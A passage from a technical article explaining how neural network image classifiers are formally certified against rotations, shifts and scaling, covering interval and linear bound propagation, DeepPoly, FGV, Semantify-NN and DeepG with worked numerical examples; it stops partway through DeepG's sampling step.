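# Certifying neural networks against geometric transformations by bounding the set of reachable images

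## Transformed images and the two steps of certification

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and answers with the class that scores highest. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, and small changes to an image can change their answer. Most research on this weakness concerns pixel noise, where an adversary makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker while the picture stays in place. Geometric transformations, such as rotating a picture by a few degrees, shifting it or enlarging it, can also make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

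Geometric certification means trying to prove, for one image and a whole range of transformations, that no such error exists. The guarantee is deterministic and covers every angle in the range, whereas guarantees from randomized smoothing, a statistical alternative, hold only with high probability. Much of the motivation comes from safety-critical engineering. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

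### How a transformed image comes about

A program that rotates a digital image works backwards. It goes through the pixels of the new image one at a time and computes, for each, the point of the original image that ends up there. (Working forwards would drop the old pixels onto points between the new ones and leave gaps.) The map from new coordinates to old ones is the inverse of the transformation. With coordinates measured from the centre of the image, Cohen and colleagues give these formulas:

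| Transformation | Parameter | Source point of the output pixel $(x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle $\theta$ | $(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\; -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$ |
| Translation | shifts $v_1, v_2$ | $(x - v_1,\; y - v_2)$ |
| Scaling | factor $\lambda$ | $(x/\lambda,\; y/\lambda)$ |
| Shearing | factor $m$ | $(x - m y,\; y)$ |

The transformation parameter κ is the number or numbers that specify the transformation. Its allowed values form an interval, such as all angles from −10° to 10°, or a box when κ consists of several numbers, as with a shift in two directions or a rotation followed by a scaling.

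The source point seldom falls exactly on a pixel of the original, so the program has to blend the pixels around it. The usual rule is bilinear interpolation. Let $(u, v)$ be the source point and $(i, j)$ the lower-left corner of the unit square, or interpolation cell, that contains it. Write $s = u - i$ and $t = v - j$ for the position of the source point within the cell, so that both lie between 0 and 1. The blended value is

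$$(1-s)(1-t)\,p_{i,j} \;+\; s(1-t)\,p_{i+1,j} \;+\; (1-s)\,t\,p_{i,j+1} \;+\; s\,t\,p_{i+1,j+1},$$

where $p$ holds the pixel values of the original image. Each of the four neighbouring pixels gets a weight of 1 if the source point sits right on it, and the weight shrinks to 0 at the far sides of the cell. The four weights always add up to 1. Other rules exist: Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, gave what they believed to be the first proofs of robustness to rotation with interpolation, and they weighted the neighbours by straight-line distance.

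The last step turns the interpolated value ξ into the final pixel value αξ + β, where α changes the contrast and β the brightness. The parameter κ then includes α and β as well as the geometric parameters.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a certifier called DeepG, includes a worked example using a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Pixels are spaced two units apart so that all their coordinates are odd numbers, which puts a factor of ¼ in front of the paper's interpolation formula. When the digit is rotated by −45°, the output pixel (5, 1) has its source point at (2√2, 3√2), roughly (2.83, 4.24), in the cell between the pixels (1, 3) and (3, 5). Blending the values at the four corners of that cell gives the output pixel a value of about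 0.30.

### The reachable set and the pixel curve

The reachable set contains every image that one original image can turn into as κ runs over its allowed values. An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. Rotating the image through a range of angles moves that point along a curve, which is the reachable set. A transformation with two parameters gives a surface instead. Neither set has any volume, because κ determines all the pixels together and they cannot vary independently.

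Definitions in the literature do not always require all pixels to share the same κ. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the attack set pixel by pixel, so each pixel may take any value that some κ gives it, even if other pixels would need a different κ. Read literally, this set is the smallest box containing the reachable set, and it is much larger than the reachable set itself.

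The pixel curve is the value of one pixel of the transformed image as a function of κ. For a rotation, it bends even within a single interpolation cell, because the weights multiply a term in $u$ by a term in $v$, and both $u$ and $v$ are mixtures of sines and cosines of the angle. (For a purely horizontal shift, only $u$ changes, at a constant rate, so the curve consists of straight pieces.) Where the source point crosses from one cell into the next, new pixels replace some of the four neighbours. The curve stays continuous there because the replaced pixels have weight zero on the border, but its slope generally jumps, forming a kink, because the brightness of the new neighbours can be unrelated to that of the old ones.

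Both effects show up in the pixel (5, 1) of the MNIST example when the angle runs from 0 to 45° the other way. Balunović and colleagues list its value at five angles:

| Angle (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

By the rotation formula, the kink is at 2·arctan(1/5), about 0.39 radians, where the source point passes exactly through the pixel (5, −1) into the diagonally opposite cell. The output pixel loses 0.06 of its brightness between 0.1 and 0.4 radians, and 0.48 over the next 0.3 radians. A certifier must bound a curve like this for every pixel, and the curves can all differ in shape.

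### Why noise balls and grids of angles fall short

Verifiers for pixel noise existed before anyone tried to certify rotations, but reusing them unchanged makes the test too strict. They check a ball of noise, which is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. The ball contains every rotation in the range if ε is large enough, but a rotation of a few degrees can change a pixel at the edge of a pen stroke from nearly white to nearly black, which pushes ε towards 1. At ε = 0.5, the ball around any image already includes the uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5. No classifier can then pass the test for both a 3 and an 8, because it would have to assign the grey image to both classes.

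*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a noise ball underestimates robustness to colour changes. On one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the noise ball certified an average change in lightness of 0.00043. A grid search found no errors until 0.263 on average, about 600 times further out. Tracking the lightness parameter itself and splitting its range into pieces certified 0.244, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the noise ball rather than the network. The paper reports no such figures for a noise ball around rotations, but they would probably be no better, because rotations change pixels far less evenly than lightness does.

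The other shortcut is to try many angles, but this proves nothing about the angles in between. Mohapatra and colleagues imagine an attacker who sweeps from 0° to 90° in a million steps. Even if the classifier is right at 30° and at the next step, 30.00009°, some angle between them may still fool it.

The exception is transformations that round each source point to the nearest pixel instead of interpolating, because they produce only finitely many distinct images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presented VeriVis, a tool that runs the network on all of them. As the rotation angle grows, each source point moves along a circle, and the image changes only when a point crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns of pixels, so it is enough to test one angle between consecutive crossings. The number of distinct images grows with the square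 of the number of pixels for rotation and scaling, and with the cube for shearing. Rotating a 224×224 image between −2° and 2° gives at most 95,496 distinct images, and checking them on the large classifier VGG-19 took about 12 minutes per original image. The method gives a complete answer without access to the network's weights. Over ten test images, VGG-19 changed its label on an average of 25,308 rotated versions per image.

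Shifts by whole pixels are likewise finite, and Mohapatra and colleagues enumerated them in under a second and a half per network tested. Enumeration is impossible with interpolation, because every pixel changes continuously with the angle and the reachable set is uncountable. Rounding the blended values to 256 grey levels would make the set finite again, but each pixel would add a new image to the list every time its value crossed a level.

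### The certification problem and its two steps

Let $x$ be the image, $c$ its true class, $g_x(\kappa)$ the transformed image and $f_i$ the network's score for class $i$. The network is robust on this image if

$$f_c(g_x(\kappa)) - f_i(g_x(\kappa)) > 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } \kappa \text{ and every class } i \neq c.$$

The left side is the margin against class $i$, and the task is to find the smallest margin over the range. This is difficult because the pixel curves bend and have kinks, and the network applies many non-linear layers to them.

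The methods that follow therefore work in two steps. First, they compute a set $C$, called the over-approximation or relaxation, that contains the whole reachable set and has a simple description. This description may use constant limits on each pixel, limits that are linear in κ, or several linear limits at once. Second, they pass $C$ to a verifier, a program that computes a lower limit on the margin over all of $C$. If that limit is positive for every wrong class, the network correctly classifies every image in $C$, including every transformed image in the range.

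What makes the argument valid is containment. A method is sound if it never certifies a property that is false, and the two-step method is sound as long as no step loses a reachable point. Singh and colleagues state the condition for a single layer. Let $a$ be the verifier's description of a set, say a list of upper and lower limits; let $\gamma(a)$ be the set of points it describes, $f$ the layer, and $f^{\#}$ the verifier's substitute for that layer. Then

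$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^{\#}(a)).$$

Every value the layer can produce must lie within the new description. If this holds for each layer, and $C$ contains every reachable image, then the final description contains every score the network can produce for those images. The new description may also contain values that no real input produces, which makes the result less precise but never invalid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, attributes soundness to containment and tightness to how little extra volume the relaxation adds.

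The extra volume is also why a failed proof is not evidence of an attack. If the lower limit on the margin is negative, the cause may be a transformed image that fools the network, an image in $C$ that no rotation produces, or looseness in the verifier's arithmetic. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* therefore labels the verifier's two possible answers "Robust" and "Possibly non-robust". The undecided cases can outnumber the rest. In one experiment on MNIST, Balunović and colleagues combined scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5° and small changes of brightness and contrast. A random attack with 100 tries per image fooled the network on none of the images, but DeepG certified only 34% of them. For the other 66%, it is unknown whether an untried transformation in this range would fool the network.

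Some of these failures would remain however much the arithmetic improved. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. Averaging two rotated digits overlays them, and if the range of angles is wide enough, some averages can look like a different class. A single pass over the whole range must then fail, even if the network classifies every rotation correctly. This is one reason certifiers split wide parameter ranges into pieces.

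### Three kinds of verifier

A toy network from Singh and colleagues makes the main verifiers easy to compare. It has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its non-linear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2),$$

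and the two scores are $y_1 = h_3 + h_4 + 1$ and $y_2 = h_4$. The margin $y_1 - y_2$ equals $h_3 + 1$, so it is never below 1 and the first class always wins. (Its exact range is 1 to 3.) The question is which verifiers can prove it.

Interval bound propagation keeps two constants per neuron, a lower and an upper limit. For a weighted sum, the upper limit takes the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights; a ReLU acts on each limit separately. Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ both get [0, 2], $h_3$ gets [0, 4], and $h_4$ gets [0, 2]. The scores get [1, 7] and [0, 2], so the lower limit on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1, and the proof fails. The limit is loose because intervals don't record how neurons depend on each other. $h_1$ reaches 2 only when both pixels equal 1, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when the second pixel equals −1, so they can't both be 2.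 Likewise, the margin calculation uses the smallest value of $h_4$ in the first score and its largest in the second. Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) calls the method's limits "quite weak for general networks" but shows that suitable training can make them tight.

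Linear bound propagation keeps, for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit that are linear functions of earlier neurons. Weighted sums are then exact, and only the ReLU needs a relaxation. If its input $v$ lies in $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the limits are

$$\lambda v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0, 1\}.$$

DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built, picks whichever λ leaves the smaller area between the two lines. To compute a bound, it substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the input pixels remain. In the toy network, $h_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1$ and $h_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$. Adding the two cancels $x_2$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, compared with 4 from intervals. For the margin, the verifier subtracts the scores before it inserts any numbers. The two copies of $h_4$ cancel and the margin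 lies in [1, 4], so the proof succeeds. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per ReLU because with both, a sum of $p$ such neurons would have $2^p$ lower limits, and the count would grow rapidly with depth. The survey *SoK* (2020) groups DeepPoly with CROWN and Fast-Lin, which use the same idea, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still lists DeepPoly among the most widely used certifiers of its kind.

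Exact verification allows no slack at all in the network. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints where some variables may take only whole values, and it can describe a ReLU perfectly. For a neuron with input $v \in [l, u]$ and output $h$, add a switch $z$ that is either 0 or 1 and require

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge v, \quad h \le u z, \quad h \le v - l(1 - z).$$

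With $z = 1$ these constraints force $h = v$, and with $z = 0$ they force $h = 0$. A solver then minimises the margin over pixels and switches together. The toy network needs only three switches because the input of $h_3$ is never negative, and the solver would return the true minimum of 1. In the worst case, each added switch doubles the work. Exact certification is NP-hard, and Cohen and colleagues observe that MILP has trouble with large networks. Hybrid methods ease this trade-off between exactness and speed. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, combine fast over-approximation with MILP. Branch-and-bound methods split a problem into cases until quickly computed bounds decide each one. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports that these methods give definite answers on large models.

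A verifier is complete if it can decide every case, given enough time. In geometric certification, completeness refers to the set $C$ that the verifier receives. If $C$ is loose, an exact solver may find an image in it that the network misclassifies but that is not a rotation of the original. Certification can then fail even if the network classifies every rotation correctly, and a better verifier cannot make up for a loose set computed in the first step.

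### Counting certified images

Papers in this field compare methods by the certified rate, the share of test images for which the proof succeeds, but they use different denominators. Balunović and colleagues exclude images that the network misclassifies before any transformation, and report 87.8% for MNIST rotations of up to 30° either way. Cohen and colleagues divide by all test images. In the same setting, with the range cut into pieces of 6°, the network classifies 98 of 100 images correctly and they certify 86, a rate of 86.0%. Excluding the two misclassified images, as the older paper does, gives 87.8%.

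The difference is small enough to overlook on MNIST, but it grows as accuracy falls. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certify 13.0% of all images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network with an accuracy of only 26.0%. This amounts to 50% of the correctly classified images.

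## Bounding the transformation one operation at a time

A program that rotates an image is a short chain of elementary operations. It takes the sine and cosine of the angle, multiplies them by the pixel's coordinates, adds the products to find the source point, computes the interpolation weights and sums the weighted pixels. Network verifiers already bound chains of operations, so the most direct way to enclose the reachable set is to bound the transformation in the same way. Each operation gets a rule that turns limits on its inputs into limits on its output, and the certifier applies the rules in order. If every rule is sound, the resulting bounds are sound too. Supporting a new transformation requires only rules for the operations it uses.

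With intervals, the rules for arithmetic fit on three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
[a,b]+[c,d]&=[a+c,\;b+d]\\
[a,b]-[c,d]&=[a-d,\;b-c]\\
[a,b]\cdot[c,d]&=[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\;\max(ac,ad,bc,bd)]
\end{aligned}$$

For sine and cosine, the certifier evaluates the function at both ends of the range and checks whether a peak or trough lies in between.

### One pixel under rotation

In the paper that introduced DeepPoly, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) bounded rotations this way. Their rotation program gives original pixels that are less than one unit from the source point a weight of 1 minus their distance from it, then divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.

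Take an image with an odd number of rows and columns, so that coordinates measured from the centre are whole numbers. Consider the output pixel (10, 0) while the angle θ runs from 2° to 4°. Its source point is (10 cos θ, −10 sin θ). The cosine lies in [0.9976, 0.9994] and the sine in [0.0349, 0.0698], so the source point lies somewhere in the box [9.976, 9.994] × [−0.698, −0.349], inside a single interpolation cell. Two corners of that cell, (9, 0) and (9, −1), are more than one unit away and get no weight. Suppose the other two, (10, 0) and (10, −1), have brightness 0.9 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic then gives:

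| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of (10, 0) | [0.302, 0.651] | [0.302, 0.651] |
| Weight of (10, −1) | [0.349, 0.698] | [0.349, 0.697] |
| Sum of the weights | [0.651, 1.348] | [0.999, 1.000] |
| Pixel value after division | [0.227, 1.008] | [0.342, 0.621] |

Singh and colleagues narrow the interval by restricting sums to the range from 0 to 1 and by using the fact that a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9 must lie between those two values. The final interval, [0.227, 0.9], is 0.67 wide, while the true range is 0.28 wide.

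Here the source point stays in one cell. When the box of possible source points overlaps several cells, the procedure bounds the pixel over the part of the box in each cell, then takes the smallest interval that contains all the results. The original pixels can also be intervals instead of numbers, so that one run covers an adversary who adds a little noise to the image and then rotates it.

### Where the looseness comes from

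As the angle grows, the source point in the example moves away from one pixel and toward the other, so the first weight falls while the second rises, and their sum hardly changes. The addition rule nevertheless adds the largest value of the first weight, which occurs at 2°, to the largest value of the second, which occurs at 4°.

The same thing happens in the simplest possible case:

$$x \in [0,1]$$
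$$x - x \in [0-1,\; 1-0] = [-1,1]$$

The true answer is 0, but the subtraction rule takes only the two intervals as input, with no information that both describe the same number. In a rotation, nearly every operation combines quantities that depend on the same angle, so this error occurs repeatedly.

The loss of precision can be large before interpolation starts. For the output pixel (10, 10) and angles from 40° to 50°, the horizontal source coordinate is 10 cos θ + 10 sin θ. Over this range the cosine falls by as much as the sine rises, so the coordinate only varies between 14.09 and 14.14. Interval arithmetic gives [12.86, 15.32], which is about 46 times as wide, so the source point appears to span four columns of cells instead of one. Interpolation starts from these wider intervals and loses more precision, first when it combines the horizontal and vertical offsets as if they varied independently,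 then when it adds up the weighted pixels. Balunović and colleagues write that bound propagation "inherently accumulates loss for every intermediate result".

The bounds are tighter over a narrower range of angles. If the certifier splits the 2° range for the pixel (10, 0) into ten pieces of 0.2°, bounds each one and takes the smallest interval containing all ten results, it gets [0.327, 0.647]. The excess width falls from 0.39 to 0.04, roughly in proportion to the width of the pieces.

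Singh and colleagues cut the range at two levels. They divide it into batches and each batch into smaller pieces, run the interval analysis on every piece, and merge the results of a batch into one box of pixel intervals. DeepPoly then checks the network once per box. In their experiment, an adversary could change each pixel of an MNIST digit 3 by up to 0.001 and then rotate the image by any angle from −45° to 65°. They tried four combinations on a network with 610 hidden neurons:

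| Boxes | Pieces per box | Time to bound the rotation | Time to check the network | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

In the second row, cutting the range into 10,000 pieces before merging them lets interval arithmetic give close to exact limits on each pixel. The proof still fails because the merged box allows every pixel to take its value from a different angle. In the third row, each box covers only half a degree, but the proof fails because some of the pixel intervals are too wide without the finer pieces. The successful attempt needed 66,000 runs of the interval analysis to certify one small image on one small network.

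### Intervals on a graphics processor

Each run takes little computation, however, and the runs do similar work. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) accepted the looseness of intervals and focused on speed. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes the intervals for a batch of images at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

A GPU is fast when it performs the same operation everywhere, but interpolation differs from pixel to pixel. One source point may stay within a single cell while another, further from the centre, crosses several, so their sets of neighbours differ. A sequential program looks up only the neighbours it needs, but FGV treats every original pixel as a possible neighbour of every output pixel and discards the useless pairs afterwards.

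FGV first applies the inverse transformation, in interval arithmetic, to two matrices that hold the horizontal and vertical coordinates of all output pixels. This gives each output pixel an interval $\tilde u$ for the horizontal position of its source point and an interval $\tilde v$ for the vertical position. For a combination such as scaling followed by rotation, FGV chains the inverse maps.

Next comes the interpolation grid. For each output pixel and each original pixel at $(u, v)$, FGV computes the bilinear weight

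$$\max(0,\,1-|\tilde u-u|)\cdot\max(0,\,1-|\tilde v-v|),$$

again as an interval. An image with 784 pixels has 784² = 614,656 such weights. But a source point confined to a small box has only a handful of neighbours, and typically more than 99% of the weights are exactly zero.

FGV therefore stores the grid in sparse form. One list contains the non-zero weights, and two more contain the row and column of the original pixel that each weight belongs to. A fourth list records how many weights each output pixel has, so that the weights for one output pixel can be separated from those for the next.

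FGV uses brightness values only in the last step. It looks up the original pixels at the stored rows and columns, multiplies them by the weights, splits the list of products into groups using the stored counts, and sums each group. The earlier steps depend on the transformation and the size of the image but not on its content, so the same grid works for every image in the batch and every colour channel.

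Yang and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a 3×3 image whose size changes by up to 2% either way. The output pixel in the upper left corner, at (−1, 1), has a horizontal source coordinate of −1/[0.98, 1.02], or [−1.02, −0.98], and a vertical one of [0.98, 1.02]. Four original pixels get a non-zero weight:

| Original pixel | Brightness | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corner itself | 0.55 | [0.96, 1.00] | [0.53, 0.55] |
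| Its right neighbour | 0.50 | [0, 0.02] | [0, 0.01] |
| The pixel below it | 0.53 | [0, 0.02] | [0, 0.01] |
| Its diagonal neighbour | 0.49 | [0, 0.0004] | [0, 0.0002] |

The products add up to [0.53, 0.57]. The true range, found by working through the formula for each scaling factor, is 0.53 to 0.55, since no weighted average of these four pixels can be brighter than the brightest of them. The upper limit of 0.57 is too high because the upper limits on the weights add up to 1.04. The older procedure's second trimming step would have removed this error, but FGV's algorithm has no such step. The centre pixel gets the exact interval [0.49, 0.49], because scaling leaves the centre in place.

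FGV uses black for parts of the new image that have no source pixel. For other conventions, such as repeating the border pixels, it pads the original image accordingly, runs the same algorithm and crops the result.

The algorithm computes interval bounds for rotation thousands of times faster than the sequential routine in the older tool Semantify-NN, which makes very fine parameter splitting practical. For MNIST rotations, Yang and colleagues use pieces of 0.25°. With pieces this small, the interval for the source coordinate of the pixel (10, 10) near 45° is about 0.06 wide, down from 2.5 for the 10° range above. The pixel intervals across their test images average 0.010 in width, but the widest in an image is typically around 0.124, so the looseness is concentrated in a few pixels. FGV then passes the intervals through the network using interval bound propagation, which works only on networks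 trained for it.

### The transformation as extra layers

Both procedures give the verifier a box of pixel intervals that no longer includes the angle. Semantify-NN, by Mohapatra and colleagues, keeps the angle by writing the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The combined network takes the transformation parameter κ as its input and returns class scores, and the original image becomes part of the weights. The allowed values of κ form an interval or a box, which noise verifiers already accept as input. Any such verifier can be applied to the combined network as long as it has linear bounds for the functions in the new layers, even if those functions are discontinuous.

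For brightness and contrast, two ReLUs per pixel reproduce the transformation exactly. The transformed value is $y = (1+\epsilon_c)x + \epsilon_b$, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and

$$\min(\max(y,0),1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y-1).$$

Changes of hue, saturation and lightness have similar formulas. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average certified change in lightness was 0.047 with the extra layers alone, about a hundred times the average with the noise ball. Parameter splitting accounted for the rest of the improvement.

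Rotation is much less convenient. Mohapatra and colleagues use the same distance-based interpolation as the DeepPoly paper. They write each output pixel as

$$x'_{i,j} = \sum_{k,l} x_{k,l}\; m_{(k,l),(i,j)}(\theta),$$

where $m$ is the weight of the original pixel $(k,l)$ in the output pixel $(i,j)$ as a function of the angle, after division by the sum of the weights. The rotation layer has one unit for each pair of pixels, with $m$ as its activation function. The original brightness values $x_{k,l}$ are the coefficients of an ordinary linear layer that follows.

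Each weight $m$ is zero for most angles, but within a very small interval it rises to as much as 1 and falls again. Straight lines bound such a spike loosely. Suppose the source point passes directly over ten pixels as the angle grows. The upper line for each of the ten weights must be at least 1 at that weight's peak and at least 0 everywhere else, so it is at least ½ in the middle of the full angle range. Together, the ten lines allow a total weight of 5 or more there, although the true total is 1. Without any splitting, the certified angle averaged 0.63° on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.006° on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

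Ordinary parameter splitting would fix this, but Mohapatra and colleagues found that they needed around 40,000 pieces. They reduced the computation with a technique they call implicit input splitting. The verifier divides the range into pieces and, at each layer, computes a separate interval for every neuron's input on every piece. For each neuron, it then takes the smallest interval that contains all of these and derives one pair of linear bounds from it. Because all pieces share this pair, the verifier needs to build only one set of the matrices that carry the bounds through the network, however many pieces there are. Implicit splitting keeps the pieces separate in every layer and merges their intervals only to choose the linear bounds, whereas the batches in the DeepPoly experiment merge their pieces at the pixels, before they enter the network.

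How far sharing can go depends on the width of the range. On ten images and an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified angle in degrees was:

| Range certified in one pass | 1 piece | 5 implicit pieces | 10 implicit pieces | 20 implicit pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| 0.5° | 0.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 1.0° | 0.0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
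| 2.0° | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 3.0° | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

A few implicit pieces help enormously, but wide ranges need many more pieces and still give worse results. Mohapatra and colleagues suspect that their theorem about averages explains this, since pieces that share linear bounds count as a single pass.

The main experiments used ordinary pieces of 0.5°, each divided into 100 implicit pieces. The certified angle on the first MNIST network rose from 0.63° to 46.2°, and a grid search found the first errors at 51.4° on average. On a network for German traffic signs, the certified angle was 31.5° and the first errors came at 33.4°. These gaps are small, but on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network the certified angle was only 10.7° and the first errors came at 30.8°, which leaves about two thirds of the range below the first errors undecided.

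The experiments used 200 images and randomly chosen target classes, so the angles do not give certified rates against every wrong class. The paper also says that its refinement improves on the rotation certificates of Singh and colleagues by 50–100% on average. But its rotation results compare only different numbers of splits and the grid search, not the older method.

### Linear rules for every operation

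In the rotation layer, each weight is already a single function of the angle. A more literal operation-by-operation approach gives every addition and multiplication its own linear bounds in κ. This solves the problem with $x - x$, because the two copies of $x$ have the same linear expression and cancel.

Multiplication is harder. Consider $s(1-s)$ for $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the weight of one neighbour in bilinear interpolation when the source point moves along the diagonal of a cell. Its maximum is ¼, but interval arithmetic multiplies [0, 1] by [0, 1] and gets an upper limit of 1. A linear rule for products does better, but its upper limit must hold for every pair of factors in that range, so it must be at least 0 when both factors are 0 and at least 1 when both are 1. Because the limit is linear, it is then at least ½ when both factors are ½. The pair (1, 1) never occurs, since one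 factor is 1 minus the other, but a rule that uses only the range of each factor can't exclude it. If the certifier instead bounds $s(1-s)$ as one function of $s$, it can use the constant ¼ as the upper limit.

Balunović and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. The most precise option would have been to track all linear relations between all quantities, but the worst-case running time of that method grows exponentially with the number of variables, and every pixel adds one. They therefore extended DeepPoly with hand-made rules for addition and multiplication. They compared it with intervals and with DeepG, which samples the pixel curve and fits linear bounds to the whole transformation at once. The shares of images certified were:

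| Transformation | Intervals | Linear rules per operation | Whole transformation at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

The linear rules are clearly better than intervals, but they certify only about a sixth to a third as many images as the bounds on the whole transformation. They also take more work to design, and would need further rules for sine and cosine to handle rotation, which the test left out. The ranges tested were also modest, and hardly anyone would notice a shift of a quarter of a pixel.

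The zeros for intervals are typical of harder settings, but intervals do certify some images in easier ones. In a larger comparison, Balunović and colleagues gave both kinds of bounds to the same verifier with the same splits, and refined the intervals until both methods took about equally long. Intervals certified 7.1% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30° and 28.4% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, while DeepG certified 87.8% in each case. For transformations with two or more parameters, intervals certified at most 3.5% of images and DeepG certified 34% to 77%.

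### Newer general-purpose tools

The hand-made rules date from 2019, and verifiers for general non-linear functions have improved considerably since then. The software library auto_LiRPA propagates linear bounds through arbitrary computations and supports trigonometric functions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on auto_LiRPA, placed first in the field's annual competition that year. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can, rather than fixing them by a rule.

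*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, a part of α,β-CROWN that splits the input range of a non-linear function, such as a sine, and bounds the function separately on each part. GenBaB finds good split points in a lookup table computed in advance. Its applications include the control of alternating-current power grids, whose equations combine sines, cosines and products much as a rotation does.

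In the example of $s(1-s)$, better slopes alone would not help, because no linear rule for the product gets below ½ at the midpoint. But if the verifier splits the range of $s$ in half, the excess at the middle of each half is 1/16, compared with ¼ at the middle of the full range. These tools could therefore plausibly recover much of the precision the 2019 rules lost, though the verifier would have more cases to check.

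However, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 comparison with them, so it is unclear how far the gap has narrowed. The competition doesn't settle this, because its benchmark on camera motion, MetaRoom, supplies finished pixel intervals and the verifiers never have to bound the transformation itself. The best available hint is the design of Super-DeepG, the 2026 certifier that Cohen and colleagues built inside auto_LiRPA. They could have assembled rotation from the library's existing operations, but they added the whole transformation as a single custom operation, on the grounds that bounding the cosine, the maximum and the absolute value one by one often gives loose results.

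## One linear bound per pixel by sampling and Lipschitz correction

Balunović and colleagues designed DeepG to treat the whole chain from transformation parameter to pixel value as one function, which avoids losing precision at intermediate steps. DeepG needs the pixel value at any given κ and a limit on how steeply that value can change over a range of κ. It can compute both for any composition of rotation, shift, scaling, shearing, brightness and contrast. According to the conference's meta-review, the work was apparently the first that could verify non-trivial combinations of such transformations.

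### The best pair of lines

For each pixel, DeepG looks for one lower and one upper limit that are linear in κ. With a single parameter these are straight lines below and above the pixel curve. With several parameters they are planes, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Let $G(\kappa)$ be the pixel curve and $h$ the range of parameters, or one piece of it if the certifier has split the range. The best lower limit solves

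$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{V}\int_{h}\bigl(G(\kappa)-(w^{\top}\kappa+b)\bigr)\,d\kappa\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\top}\kappa+b\le G(\kappa)\ \text{ for all }\kappa\in h,$$

where $V$ is the volume of $h$. The integral is the volume between the curve and the limit, and dividing by $V$ turns it into an average gap. The upper limit solves the mirror image of this problem. Each pixel has its own problem, so a computer can work on many pixels in parallel.

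The average of a linear function over a box equals its value at the centre, and the average of $G$ doesn't depend on the line. Under this objective, the best lower line is therefore the one that is highest at the centre of the box while staying below $G$ everywhere in it.

Solving this exactly is hard because the constraint covers infinitely many values of κ. DeepG first solves an easier problem that imposes the constraint only at sampled values, then corrects the result.

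### Step 1: fitting a line under samples

DeepG draws $N$ random parameters $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$ from the range, computes the pixel value at each, and solves

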